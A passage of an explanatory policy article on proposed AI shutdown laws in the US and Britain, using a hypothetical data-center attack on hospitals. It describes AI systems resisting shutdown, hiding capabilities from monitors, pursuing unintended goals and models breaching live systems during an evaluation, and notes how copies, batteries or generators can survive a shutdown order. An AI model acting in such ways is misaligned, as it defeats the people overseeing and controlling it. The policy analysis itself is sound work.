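- The company operates the system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.
- A "covered incident" has already occurred.

Read literally, the revenue test leaves out new systems. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the bill would not cover it until 2028, however dangerous it was. The Secretary could probably fix this, because the bill requires annual updates to the definitions.

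A covered incident can be unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It can also be interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, or a system hiding its capabilities or actions from those monitoring it. Finally, it can be a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum harm required.

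The Cedar Bend attack would probably count as a loss of control if nobody had told the system to break into hospitals. But if the company had directed the attack, its lawyers could argue that the system was doing what its operator intended. The bill would then not apply, though the company would have admitted to a crime, and prosecutors would have to use criminal law to stop the attack.

#### Orders and penalties

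The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and choose a response proportionate to the incident. The company might have to suspend one user's account, stop the system from answering requests or shut it down entirely. When writing the rules that companies must follow before any incident, the Secretary would also have to consider gentler steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or switching customers to an earlier version.

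After an order, the company would have to preserve the system's data, warn users and confirm that it had complied, and inspectors would check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill sets no expiration date for an order and does not protect a company from lawsuits by its customers.

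A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, and up to $2 million for other violations. At the maximum rate, a company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to wait. The Secretary would also have to offer a hearing before imposing a fine, so the company would not be fined by evening.

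The bill would not let the Secretary command Bay Electric. If Cedar Bend's owner refused to comply, the Secretary could ask the Attorney General to sue. The bill would help most at that point, because it would give the judge a clear violation to act on even if nobody had committed a crime.

#### The exclusion for testing

An incident is covered only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or trying to make it misbehave, to find its weaknesses. The exclusion means developers don't have to report every failure they provoke on purpose, but it may also leave out the kind of breach that led to the bill. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident happened during an internal evaluation that prompted models to find and exploit weaknesses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

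The government could argue that the test ended when the models reached another company's live systems, because the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. OpenAI could rely on the phrase "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. One of the two models was also unreleased, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, so the bill might not have covered it anyway. Congress could solve much of the problem by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test.

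The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. It had at least 11 cosponsors by October 5, including two Republicans (PolicyRisk, 2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in January. If it doesn't pass, he would be well placed to reintroduce it because he joins the House Democratic leadership that month.

#### Objections to the bill

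Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, considers it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to stop an intrusion immediately. He thinks misuse is far more likely, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

Cedar Bend partly supports his doubts about speed. The Secretary would need to consult two other officials, decide that an incident had occurred and probably go to court if the company refused. But the bill would also require companies, before any incident, to build and maintain a way to shut down their systems. If a company cooperated, that preparation could save more time than the emergency order.

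The definition of loss of control is so broad that officials could misuse it. An AI assistant that deletes the wrong files could arguably meet it, and any system with millions of users will make mistakes like that. An official who wanted to punish a company could search for such a mistake to justify an order. The requirement of a proportionate response and the Secretary's duty to report the order to Congress would help the company in court, but the system could be off for weeks before a ruling. A minimum level of harm and a time limit like the 15 days in section 215A would make misuse harder.

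The Secretary must find that an incident has happened before issuing an order, so false alarms are less likely than under a law that allowed orders based on predictions. But the order may come too late. If officials discovered on Monday that the Cedar Bend system was likely to attack hospitals on Tuesday, the bill might not let them act until the attack happened.

A shutdown could also disrupt businesses that rely on the system, a concern raised in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). Switching customers to an earlier version would reduce the damage, but only if the company had kept one ready that did not have the same problem.

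Thierer also worries that companies will meet the government's standard and stop there, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". Lieu says a kill switch is "imperative" and the government needs clear authority to use it, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). Some people in the industry also want stronger controls. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that AI has an accelerator but no brake, Infostart reported.

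### Britain's shutdown amendments

British supporters of a kill switch tried to add one to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends the country's cybersecurity rules to data centers. The bill would cover most sites with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

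Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 colleagues from several parties proposed new clause 12, published in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down a data center or an AI system it used. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a breach or failure of important computer systems, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Such risks included large-scale disruption of essential services and severe harm to human life.

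NC12 would have suited the Cedar Bend case well. It covered attacks directed by people as well as those that nobody intended, and the minister could have acted before anyone died. Data centers would have had to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular exercises. If a company broke these rules, officials could have entered the data center and turned off the systems themselves. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. The High Court could have canceled requirements imposed under the enforcement powers or ordered compensation.

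The clause, NC12, would not have applied to an AI system that was helping someone design a virus unless the system had also compromised a computer network. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, said it would help if someone were developing dangerously powerful AI in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. That is doubtful, because the clause covered only systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services, and a system still in development might be available to neither.

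The Commons debated NC12 on June 16, 2026, but did not add it to the bill. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed another shutdown power in the House of Lords. He described it as a democratically accountable way to "halt a runaway system", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

The government rejected the idea on September 11. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", a spokesperson said in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), adding that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. A British switch would indeed have limited effect, since many of the models used in Britain run abroad, but that is a weak reason to leave a dangerous system running in a British building. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported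 a related objection, that British firms would still depend on foreign technology.

According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government proposed its own amendment on October 19 to help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Later regulations would supply the details. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) criticized the amendment for giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. She warned that such rules could delay British access to new models. Neither article describes a power to shut anything down.

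The bill was not yet law on November 28. The Commons had considered the Lords' changes four days earlier, and the bill was due back in the Lords on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). It is unclear whether the government's AI clause survived unchanged.

### Choosing who receives the order

The American bill is aimed at the companies that operate AI systems, and NC12 was aimed mainly at data centers. Neither relies on the utility. Each choice has a different effect:

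| Order to | What it can stop | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | One system at every site the developer controls | Copies that other companies run |
| Data center | Some or all of the computers at one site, including those on backup power | The same system at other sites |
| Utility | Grid power to one site | Computers on batteries or generators |

An order to the developer does the least harm to everyone else, because it can stop one AI system while payroll software and hospital records in the same building keep running. It works only if the developer is willing and able to comply. The data center's staff can act without the developer's help, and they know how to turn off the generators. An order to the utility is the least selective, and it misses sites with another source of power, as Sichuan's cryptocurrency mines showed. But the utility can carry it out even if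 everyone at the site refuses to cooperate.

At Cedar Bend the developer and the data center are the same company, so if it refuses to comply, neither of the more precise orders would work. The judge could still give the company until 2 p.m. to stop the AI system and until 3 p.m. to shut down the site. Bay Electric would open the breakers at 4 p.m., with officers inside to keep the generators off. The judge would have to sign the order by early afternoon, a few hours sooner than the ordinary estimate, so the government's lawyers should start drafting before they know whether the company will cooperate.
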